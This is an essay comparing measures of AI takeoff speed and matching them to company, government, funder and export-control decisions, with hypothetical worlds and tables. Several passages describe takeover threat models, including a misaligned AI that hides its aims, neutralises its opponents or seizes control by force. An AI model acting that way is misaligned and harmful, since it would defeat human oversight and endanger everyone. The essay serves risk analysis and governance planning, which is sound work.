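# Which AI takeoff measures matter for safety and governance decisions

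## What takeoff is and how its speed has been measured

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that works on long-run questions about AI, describes it more loosely as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers on AI risk have argued about takeoff since the late 2000s, mostly about its raw speed, meaning the calendar time between two milestones of capability or economic growth. Their forecasts run from minutes to centuries, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they choose different milestones. People who say "slow takeoff" have often meant different periods.

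### Why AI that builds AI could make takeoff fast

Most technologies do little of the work of improving themselves. AI can do some of it. A coding assistant that performs 1% of the work on the next model brings that model forward a little, and a system able to do everything a human researcher does could in principle perform all of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the dynamics as a fraction:

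rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, reconstructs his argument. As AI nears human level, it attracts more interest and money, so optimization power grows. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress keeps accelerating unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

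Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gave rough numbers for both halves of the fraction, which Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces. In his example, 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Because the easy discoveries are made first, Davidson assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time human-level AI arrives. But training a system takes far more computing power than running it. A developer who trained the system with 10^32 arithmetic operations over four months, and then used a tenth of the same chips to run copies at 10^16 operations a second each, would have about 100 million artificial researchers. The workforce would then have grown 5,000-fold while recalcitrance had grown 100-fold. Dividing 4 million researcher-years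 by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson puts it at roughly a month.

The weak point is the assumption that 100 million researchers would do 100 million times as much work as one. Some tasks must be done in sequence, and AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. Sceptics expect the first few thousand copies to do all the work that doesn't require a long training run or a new chip factory, leaving the other copies waiting.

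Grace's doubt is about how soon the feedback loop would start to matter. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spend about half a percent of their hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. Such feedback becomes noticeable only when an organisation produces a very large share of its own inputs. Grace also suspects that developers will have used up the easy gains on Bostrom's list, such as buying more hardware or having the system read the whole internet, before AI reaches human level. She has turned out to be right about reading, since developers now train language models on much of the internet from the start. The case for a fast takeoff then rests on automating research itself.

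### Three measures of raw speed

Bostrom defines takeoff as the period between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He justified these classes by what people could still do in the time available. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to build new institutions and engineers time to test each generation of systems before the next. In a takeoff lasting hours, people could rely only on preparations they had already made. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

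In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by the growth of world economic output. He called takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system before anyone built the full version, and that the worse version would already transform the economy.

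"Slow" is misleading, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent times. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson restates the criterion as a ratio between successive doubling times. World output took 223 years over the doubling that ended in 1820, then 83 years over the next and 33 over the one after, giving ratios between 2 and 3. The five doublings since 1913 all have ratios below 2, and the latest took 19 years. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast takeoff and 2 or less as slow. His best guess was that the transition would include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with more than a 20% chance of one above 8. Even this middling forecast has few economic precedents, the likeliest being the agricultural revolution.

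Davidson's preferred measure of takeoff speed is the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any work that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. He weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their workflows and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and "automate" requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as driverless cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, half of which goes to labour.

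Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) that developers need to train the 100% system rather than the 20% one. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. With human investment alone, he estimates that developers cover about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives eight years. A more careful simulation of the same case gives 12. Adding the feedback loop, in which AI automates part of the research and of the economy, cuts the 12 years to 5. Running the model many times with varied inputs gives a median of about three years. His personal estimate has the same median, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years,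 and he called these probabilities "massively in flux". People often quote the three-year figure without this range, whose ends differ more than sixtyfold.

Davidson's takeoff period also ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. It ends at AI that matches human professionals at essentially all cognitive tasks, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Davidson thought the further step to superintelligence would take less than a year. His estimates therefore imply a takeoff of three years by his own definition and some months by Bostrom's.

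### Takeoff of capabilities and takeoff of impacts

Bostrom and Davidson measure takeoff speed by how quickly AI capabilities improve, while Christiano measures it by how quickly the world changes as a result. Davidson calls these capability takeoff and impact takeoff. A fast takeoff of one kind makes a fast takeoff of the other more likely, but either can be faster than the other.

Capabilities run ahead when something stands between an able system and its use. Regulation, safety concerns or a shortage of equipment might hold back advanced AI for decades, so that a sudden jump in ability turns into a gradual change in the economy. The physical economy can impose a similar limit with no regulator involved. Suppose that output Y depends on cognitive labour L and on everything else, K, through

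Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

a standard formula in which ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = −0.5, the value Davidson considers closest to comparable economic cases, start with L and K both equal to 1 and let L grow without limit. The first term vanishes and Y approaches (½)^(−2), which is 4. Davidson's fuller growth model has much the same ceiling: with physical capital and technology fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. A civilisation could go from 100 billion artificial workers to a trillion and see much less than a doubling of output.

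AI's impacts grow faster than its capabilities when adoption speeds up as systems improve. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, takes control by force. Economic statistics would give no warning before the takeover.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that slow progress can also look sudden for a purely arithmetical reason, because the AI-driven part of the economy is too small to matter until it is nearly dominant. Suppose that part grows fourfold every year, without jumps, while everything else grows by 3%. When the first one-year doubling of world output begins, AI accounts for about a third of output, and total output has risen by only about 67% over the preceding four years. No four-year doubling has come first, so takeoff is fast on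 Christiano's criterion. If the AI part instead grew threefold a year, also without jumps, total output would have risen by about 119% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and takeoff would be slow.

Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff but harder to forecast, because more things influence it. He mostly reports capability measures for that reason, and because GDP lags behind capabilities, perhaps by long enough for dangerous capabilities to arrive before GDP growth speeds up. However, statistical offices measure GDP, while nobody can directly measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate.

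### Two milestones within an AI company

A third way of timing takeoff is to track events inside a leading developer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, takes this approach, and two of its milestones have come into wider use. An Automated Coder is an AI that can fully automate a developer's coding work, replacing the entire coding staff. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, describes the second milestone slightly more strongly, as AI that "dominates" top experts. Anyone timing the interval between the milestones should specify which wording they are using, because AI could equal the best experts noticeably earlier than it beats them.

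Once coding is automated, the main skill left to automate is research taste, which means choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. Ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, but AI gets better at finding them as it improves. If AI improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and takeoff can be very fast even without more chips. Otherwise progress may fizzle out until developers get more computing power. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less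 on takeoff speeds than on dates. The August 2026 proposals use an illustrative 1.5 years for the shorter step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

### The pace in late 2026

Compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson assumed. His model first gave AGI around 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The current pace is usually measured by the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. METR (January 2026), in "Time Horizon 1.1", put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are slower. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?", got 4.2 months, using the stricter horizon at which models succeed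 80% of the time, and Anthropic (June 2026), in "When AI builds itself", says roughly four months. The most recent progress is hard to measure because the best models have reached 16 hours, and METR (May 2026), in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", calls values above that unreliable with its present tasks. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, says that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies that the work goes at most about 1.35 times as fast, if the other 74% takes people as long as before.

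### What speed stood for

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration because he thought it indicated which responses would be possible. Others give similar reasons for caring about speed. The French AI safety centre CeSIA uses the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Developers can now patch a jailbreak in the next version, but in a fast takeoff they might have to fix every such vulnerability before release. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions will have to make decisions much faster than they were designed to. Davidson says only that takeoff speed matters because it is correlated with other things he cares about, such as how early clear evidence of danger arrives, how long researchers can work on systems resembling the dangerous ones, and how many actors are still competing. Speed can mislead if takeoffs of equal length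 leave people with different chances to act. Is there a better measure of the chance to respond?

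## Choosing a measure by the decision it has to inform

No single measure of takeoff suits every decision. A company deciding whether to halt a training run needs to know how soon a competitor would overtake it, while a legislature needs to know how long it will have to pass a law once the danger is plain. Choosing a measure therefore starts with naming the decision. An analyst can then test whether a quantity matters by assuming a fixed takeoff duration, varying that quantity across its plausible range, and checking whether the best choice changes. If it does, the decision-maker needs an estimate of that quantity, because a forecast of takeoff speed alone won't settle the choice.

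Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI forecasts in general in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They argue that officials have underused these forecasts, partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how AI's course would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They also argue that governments should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and adjust workforce policy to observed job losses and productivity changes. Workforce policy therefore needs an economic measure of takeoff. They think investment in innovation should go ahead whatever officials believe about dates, so no takeoff measure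 passes the relevance test for that decision.

### Two takeoffs of equal length

Takeoff lasts 24 months in two hypothetical worlds, A and B, but the other dates differ. The warning interval is the time from the first clear warning sign to the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 24 months | 24 months |
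| First clear warning sign | month 2 | month 16 |
| Point of no return | month 20 | month 18 |
| Warning interval | 18 months | 2 months |
| Leading developer's lead over its nearest follower | 9 months | 1 month |

Suppose the government in each world needs six months to pass an emergency law. In world A it can wait for the warning, start work in month 2 and have the law in force by month 8, with a year to spare. In world B a law started at the warning would take effect in month 22, four months too late, so the government has to draft the law in advance or act on weaker evidence. An adviser who knew only that takeoff would last two years would have to give both governments the same advice.

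Raw speed can also change without changing the decision. If takeoff in world B lasted 48 months, and the warning still came two months before the point of no return, the law would still be four months late.

### What speed stands in for

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives five reasons for caring about speed, each about something he expects to vary with it. The first is what he calls warning shots, meaning how long before the point of no return people will have clear evidence that AI is dangerous, and how long before it they will have clear evidence that AI will transform the world. In a faster takeoff, people have less time to respond and fewer of them are paying attention. According to a slide deck on the same research, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, warnings about capability bring in more companies and governments, while warnings about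 risk help them agree and coordinate. An impressive product launch could therefore add competitors without making any of them more careful.

Davidson also expects alignment research on near-dangerous systems to be particularly valuable. These systems are similar in structure and behaviour to AI that could cause a catastrophe, but can't yet do such harm. Developers may build them before the dangerous ones, and a fast takeoff shortens the time for studying them. A fast takeoff also gives AI less time to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

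Takeoff speed also matters for two less obvious reasons. First, in a slow takeoff, weaker systems have time to change the world before stronger ones arrive, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. Detailed plans made beforehand may then no longer fit, and Davidson thinks this might favour building up general influence instead. Second, for given training requirements, a fast takeoff implies a later AGI, because earlier systems will have done less to speed up research. People would then have more time to prepare before takeoff starts but less time during it.

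Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay that Davidson cites, had already gone further. He proposed to define takeoff as slow to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Warning shots: smaller failures, from which people can learn, come before any catastrophic failure of alignment.
- Heterogeneity: the relevant AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being lightly adjusted copies of one trained model.
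- Risk awareness: far more people are far more worried about AI.
- Multipolarity: many projects share in the progress.
- Craziness: new technologies and other upheavals have made the world very different from what people expected.

The conditions apply to what he calls the crucial period, which leads up to the first major potential point of no return. That point may come years before any AI system takes power, as Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*.

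Davidson and Kokotajlo both list warnings, the spread of power among developers, and changes in the world before the dangerous systems arrive. Only Davidson includes the time for alignment work and the date of AGI, and only Kokotajlo includes whether the systems differ from one another. Both treat speed as a proxy for the factors they list, but their larger disagreement is over how to use those factors. Davidson keeps calendar time as his measure and offers the factors as reasons to care about it, while Kokotajlo drops calendar time and uses the factors as the definition.

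The conditions in Kokotajlo's definition can conflict. For example, World A has 18 months of warning, which makes its takeoff slow on that condition, but one developer is nine months ahead of everyone else, which makes it fast on multipolarity. World B has little warning and a close race. Kokotajlo doesn't weight the conditions, so we can't tell from his definition which takeoff is slower. Not all five conditions are clearly good, either. Competition among many projects makes it harder for each to seize control, but also harder for each to pause. A decision-maker does better to use whichever condition bears on the decision.

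### Two scenarios in which the definitions disagree

Kokotajlo mainly criticizes Christiano's criterion, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. He describes one scenario that is slow by his own definition and fast by Christiano's, and another where the reverse is true.

In the first scenario, companies need several years to deploy a new AI technology widely enough to affect world output. An AI system that hides its real aims can reach the point of no return much sooner, because it only has to neutralise the people who might oppose it. By the time such a system exists, weaker AI has made a great deal of money and alarmed almost everyone, there have been many warning signs, and many developers are running many kinds of system. Kokotajlo counts this as a slow takeoff. World output is still growing at 3% a year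 when the point of no return passes. Soon afterwards AI research accelerates sharply, and output growth jumps to 300% a year. Output had risen by only about 13% over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast on Christiano's criterion. A government that watched only output would have missed years of usable evidence and seen growth accelerate only after the point of no return.

In the second scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs and produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy around the clock at human speed would cost about $88 million a year, which is far too expensive for replacing ordinary workers but affordable for influencing a government. The AGI is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at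 predicting what people will do. It soon neutralises its opposition, and the point of no return passes. Output then grows gradually, because the system is expensive and its developers' restrictions on it take time to remove. World output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though a single project ran it and outsiders had little warning.

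Kokotajlo presents the two scenarios only as possibilities, so they can't show how often the definitions would diverge. He expects some correlation between the definitions, though probably not a very strong one. The correlation depends largely on how quickly AI products spread. If companies could design and sell them within months, output would often accelerate while people could still respond. In Davidson's growth model, by contrast, a shortage of physical capital can hold output back however much cognitive labour AI supplies.

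Kokotajlo also considers the objection that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some growth should come first. He replies that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks before growth rose noticeably, and that those tasks could well include enough to bring about a point of no return.

### The quarrel over the word "slow"

The two definitions use the same words, which makes matters worse. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* on the forum LessWrong, complained that Christiano had used "slow" to mean smooth, while newcomers take it to mean longer. A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with a graph in which the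 "slow" curve is higher than the other at every date. Raemon feared that policymakers would take "slow" to mean they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

One commenter on Raemon's post pointed out that a takeoff can be both smooth and short. For example, developers might reach superintelligence simply by training ever larger models, with the first AI able to transform the economy taking 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence taking 10^34. Progress would have no jumps, yet the two systems might arrive only a year apart. The commenter cared about durations, especially the time from AI that triples the output of research staff to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete.

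Another commenter objected to every pair of opposite terms. "Slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and people also disagree about where takeoff starts and ends. A good description would give AI's capabilities at each point during takeoff. The slide deck on Davidson's research partly does this by tracing how growth would speed up. In its median case, the doubling time of world output is about 21 years when full automation of cognitive tasks is ten years away, 8.4 years when it is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away.

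Larsen reaches a similar view in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. He argues that when people talk about a slow takeoff, they can easily assume other things without saying so, such as that the public has woken up or that alignment has become much easier. He prefers people to say how far apart they expect specific milestones to be, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research. In a reply, another commenter defends the distinction between smooth and sharp progress as a main source of disagreement about AI safety for about ten years, and argues that comparing dates for milestones leaves the underlying models unexamined.

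Smoothness matters for choosing research because it affects whether near-dangerous systems will exist at all. If AI improves by small steps, researchers can study a slightly weaker version of the dangerous system, but if it improves by a jump, they may never get the chance. Someone who has to schedule a law or a pause, however, still needs measures of duration.

### Matching decisions to quantities

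| Decision | Quantity that would change it | Worlds A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A company deciding whether to continue a training run | Its lead over the nearest follower, compared with the time its safeguards still need | It could pause for up to 9 months in A and stay ahead, and for 1 month in B |
| A government deciding when to intervene | The warning interval, compared with the time the government needs to respond | It can wait for the warning in A if it needs less than 18 months, and in B only if it needs less than 2 |
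| A funder choosing research | How long researchers will have near-dangerous systems to study | The figures leave this open, because such systems could appear well before or after the warning |
| A state setting export controls | Its lead over a named rival, and what either side could do with that time | If the nearest follower is the rival, 9 months in A and 1 in B |

The company's row assumes that its followers keep working at the same pace and can't use its results. Theft of the model would end the lead immediately, which is one reason to consider security in the decision. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson advised AI companies to watch for early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. They can track the pace of software progress, test whether AI completes hard research tasks unaided, and measure how much time it saves staff with surveys and randomised trials.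 He wanted companies to have outside oversight and information security in place by the time those signs appeared. A company that follows this advice needs to know whether its protections will be ready before the acceleration begins, and how long it can safely wait if they aren't, but not how long takeoff will last.

The commenter who rejected pairs of opposites suggested an interval that is useful for governments. It starts when senior officials realize that AGI is approaching and ends when a group of AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. Governments could take unprecedented action in that period. Its length depends partly on who is in office and how capable their institutions are, so it can't be predicted from a forecast of AI capabilities alone.

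The evidence that would alert officials may also stay inside companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Davidson, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers use their most advanced systems internally first and could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. They ask policymakers to consider making companies report information such as the share of research contributions that AI produces. Because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once progress accelerated, they also want governments to prepare policy measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, which is what World B's government needs.

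A funder's choice depends on how long researchers will have access to near-dangerous systems. If they will have only three months, a project that needs a year with those systems is a poor investment, and the money should go to questions they can study on today's models. With 15 months, it would make sense to hold some money back until those systems exist. Davidson's point about the strategic landscape also implies that the more the world will change before the dangerous period, the less a funder should spend now on plans that assume today's governments and companies.

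Export controls, such as limits on selling advanced chips to a rival, work mainly by changing the lead. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresaw this might strike first or threaten to. They also suggest that the spread of AI to more countries could help preserve checks on power. A state that widens its lead from one month to nine therefore gains time for caution but also gives its rival a reason to strike first. It has to decide what it wants the lead for before it can judge how large the lead should be.

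Raw speed also matters more as a second quantity for this decision than for any other. A nine-month lag is three-eighths of a two-year takeoff but less than 4% of a 20-year one, so followers that far back might be hopelessly outclassed in the first case and barely behind in the second.

### What raw speed is good for

A major advantage of raw speed is that researchers can model it from quantities with a historical record. Chan and colleagues discuss one of these, the returns to research effort (*r*), which must be above 1 for automated AI research to keep accelerating. Ho and Whitfill's estimates from three subfields of AI centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months. The data are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent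 this acceleration. Even so, the warning interval is harder to model because it depends on how politicians behave.

Speed also sets the scale for the other quantities. The warning interval equals the length of takeoff multiplied by the share of it between the warning and the point of no return. That share is 75% in world A and about 8% in world B, a ninefold difference. In the slide deck on Davidson's research, takeoff lasts about half a year in the aggressive case and about 16 years in the conservative one, roughly a thirtyfold difference. Someone that uncertain about length would learn more about the warning interval by finding out how long takeoff will last than whether its timing resembles A's or B's. Once they roughly know the length, the share matters more. Raw speed is therefore a better guide for people setting priorities many years ahead than for those already in a takeoff.

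The speed of AI progress sometimes matters directly, as in Chan and colleagues' comparison of viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. If that work takes a roughly fixed number of months, faster AI progress leaves defenders further behind.

The hardest argument for Kokotajlo to answer is that people can interpret vague measures to suit their own views. Anyone can look up world output, but people can argue indefinitely about whether "everyone is freaking out", his description of risk awareness. Differences in definition alone can shift forecasts by decades. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

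Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that output is at least concrete and easy to measure. He replied that an imprecise definition of what people care about is better than a precise definition of something else, and that it is worth working hard to make the imprecise one precise. Suppose that forecasters in worlds A and B know the length of takeoff to within 10% but the warning interval only to within a factor of two. They estimate a length of 22 to 26 months in both worlds, and a warning interval of 9 to 36 months in A and 1 to 4 months in B. A government that needs six months can wait for the warning in A but not in B, and it can learn this only from the rougher estimate.

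The reply is weaker if the government could pass its law in three months, because the estimated warning interval of 1 to 4 months in world B then doesn't settle whether there would be enough time. A precise figure for the length of takeoff still wouldn't help. The government would have to improve its estimate of the warning interval or prepare for the short end of it.

Bias is a more serious problem than imprecision because biased errors don't cancel out. A company that wants to continue a training run has a reason to call the evidence unclear, and a campaigner for a pause has a reason to treat every mishap as a warning.

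One remedy is to use a proxy that is hard to manipulate. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a much better proxy than world output, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, also proposed share prices. Share prices react to news within minutes, but they reflect expected profits, which can rise whether or not AI is becoming more dangerous.

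Larsen's named milestones seem more promising, provided people agree on the definitions before anyone has a stake in the answer. In world B, a two-month argument over whether the evidence in month 16 was clear would use up the entire warning interval.

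## Setting the end point: when outcomes can no longer be changed

The warning interval ends at the point of no return, so estimating its length requires estimating when that point would come. People could lose their influence long before superintelligence arrives, which marks the end of takeoff on Bostrom's definition. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* applies this argument to career plans. People who hope to reduce the risk from AI try to choose work that will have an effect before AI takes over, and they tend to picture a takeover as AI systems in firm political control of the world. Kokotajlo thinks they should plan for the point of no return instead. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives the example of climate change. Its effects arrive so late that the time to act may run out long before them.

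In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer keeps a superhuman AI confined to its own computers, and nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon finish similar systems, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI they release may need years to conquer the world, but people can no longer prevent that outcome. In another example, no superhuman AI exists, but weaker systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities are improving much faster than methods for aligning them. These systems earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow their progress.

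In the example of the confined AI, the point of no return has passed because persuading the rivals would take too long, so the date already allows for the time needed to respond. A planner who subtracts that time again counts it twice. In world A, the point of no return is month 20 and the government needs six months to pass its law, so it has to start by month 14. If a planner mistook month 14 for the point of no return and subtracted another six months for the law, the government would seem to have six months to spare after the warning in month 2, when it really has 12. It is safer to define the point of no return as the last day on which a measure already in force would still work, and to allow separately for the time needed to prepare it.

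### Why economic growth may give no notice

Kokotajlo's essay against GDP extends the argument to economic statistics. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster. Advances in AI would cause both, but the two may depend on different capabilities, and each capability takes time to have an effect.

Suppose AI that can speed up the world economy arrives in month 0, but companies need 36 months to build the factories and robots to use it. AI that can push people past the point of no return arrives in month 24 and needs only six months to do so. People then pass the point of no return in month 30, six months before growth accelerates, even though the economically useful AI arrived two years before the dangerous AI.

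If the economic lag were 12 months instead, faster growth would give 18 months' notice. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return, so his argument doesn't settle which comes first. It does mean that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show both that the capabilities are closely related and that the lags are similar. He also argues that if all the strategically important skills arrive together, takeoff will probably be so fast that growth figures come too late to help. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones.

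The history of technology gives some support for long economic lags. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring. A major new technology may therefore reduce output at first. Christiano, whose output criterion Kokotajlo was criticizing, still expected growth to come first. He told Kokotajlo that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they will have time to deploy each generation before a substantially better one exists. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this lag the diffusion gap. He defines it as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and he thinks it could be very short.

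Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, disagrees with Christiano in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky expects the world economy to keep to its usual growth path until the world ends abruptly. He argues that an AI designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up vaccination, because bureaucracy takes up most of the time, and that this will continue until some AI can get round the bureaucracy. Christiano's case therefore seems strongest for software that companies can adopt without anyone's permission, and weakest for medicine or transport.

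### Routes to the point of no return

Kokotajlo describes many ways people could pass the point of no return while output was still growing at its usual rate. The most direct is a political or military takeover. The skills needed to win at politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to transform an economy. AI could also become cheap enough to use for influencing a government long before it was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers, as in his scenario of an AGI that costs $10,000 an hour. Conquest can also be quick. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, though Kokotajlo concedes that many wars last longer.

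A misaligned AI might not need to conquer anyone if it could neutralise its opponents. When Kokotajlo wrote in 2020, those opponents were a tiny group of researchers, and the AI would only have to support the high-status people who were already saying that its safety scheme worked. A company or government project that dismissed the risk could also neutralise its opponents without a scheming AI, by using its own AI tools to win the argument. The opposition has grown since then. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and strikes by workers in the creative industries. But many of these protesters are worried about their jobs, and an AI or its owner might satisfy them without making anything safer.

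In a cold war between superpowers, governments might also keep the best AI research off the market, so that the capabilities existed but had little effect on output. Damage to public reasoning is the route that would need the least capable AI. Systems that were good at little except persuasion could make politics so tribal that nobody could get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously. People might also misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, though none could noticeably accelerate world growth.

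Kokotajlo argues that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one of them comes before growth accelerates. How much more likely depends on how independent the routes are. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance that at least one happened. If all five depended on the same thing, such as governments ignoring the problem, the combined chance could be close to 10%. Kokotajlo calls his list a brainstorm and gives no probabilities, so the number of routes is weak evidence that one would come before growth accelerates.

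### A precedent from before 1700

Kokotajlo's historical evidence is European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. In his view, non-Westerners could by then do little to stop Western dominance. Yet world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

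He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, because other cases might fit as well or better and it isn't clear what in this history corresponds to a failure of AI alignment. He also takes seriously an objection Christiano raised to the precedent. The case does show that one group can lose control of its future to another without any earlier jump in world output, but a single example can't show how often that happens. The word "return" is also ambiguous here. Indonesia and the Philippines became independent in the 1940s, so European rule there was reversible, but the deaths and cultural changes it brought were not, and anyone using the precedent has to say which loss they mean.

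### What output and share prices would miss

Kokotajlo's reply to the objection that profitable uses of AI should come before dangerous ones depends on what counts as noticeable growth. He explained in a comment that he meant roughly 9% a year or more, but a smaller rise could come sooner. If AI's contribution to world output grew over five years to the $10 trillion a year that Davidson thinks possible at his 20% starting point, annual growth would rise from 3% to about 5%. A government that waited for 9% might well wait too long. It could learn something earlier by investigating an unexplained rise to 5%, provided that companies had already put the technology to use.

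Kokotajlo prefers the market value of leading AI projects to economic output as a proxy. Market value can rise sooner because investors price in products that companies haven't yet deployed. A high valuation might therefore be an early sign that a commercial AI system is about to become politically powerful. But a secret state project has no share price, and a persuasion tool could damage public debate without making much money. Share prices also can't show when the end point arrives, because a company's value could keep rising after people lose control of its systems.

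### When there is no single day

Kokotajlo himself doubts that people would lose their influence in one day. They may lose it over several years, and he thinks the loss may have already begun. If the loss is gradual, any date for the end point depends on how much loss is enough to reach it.

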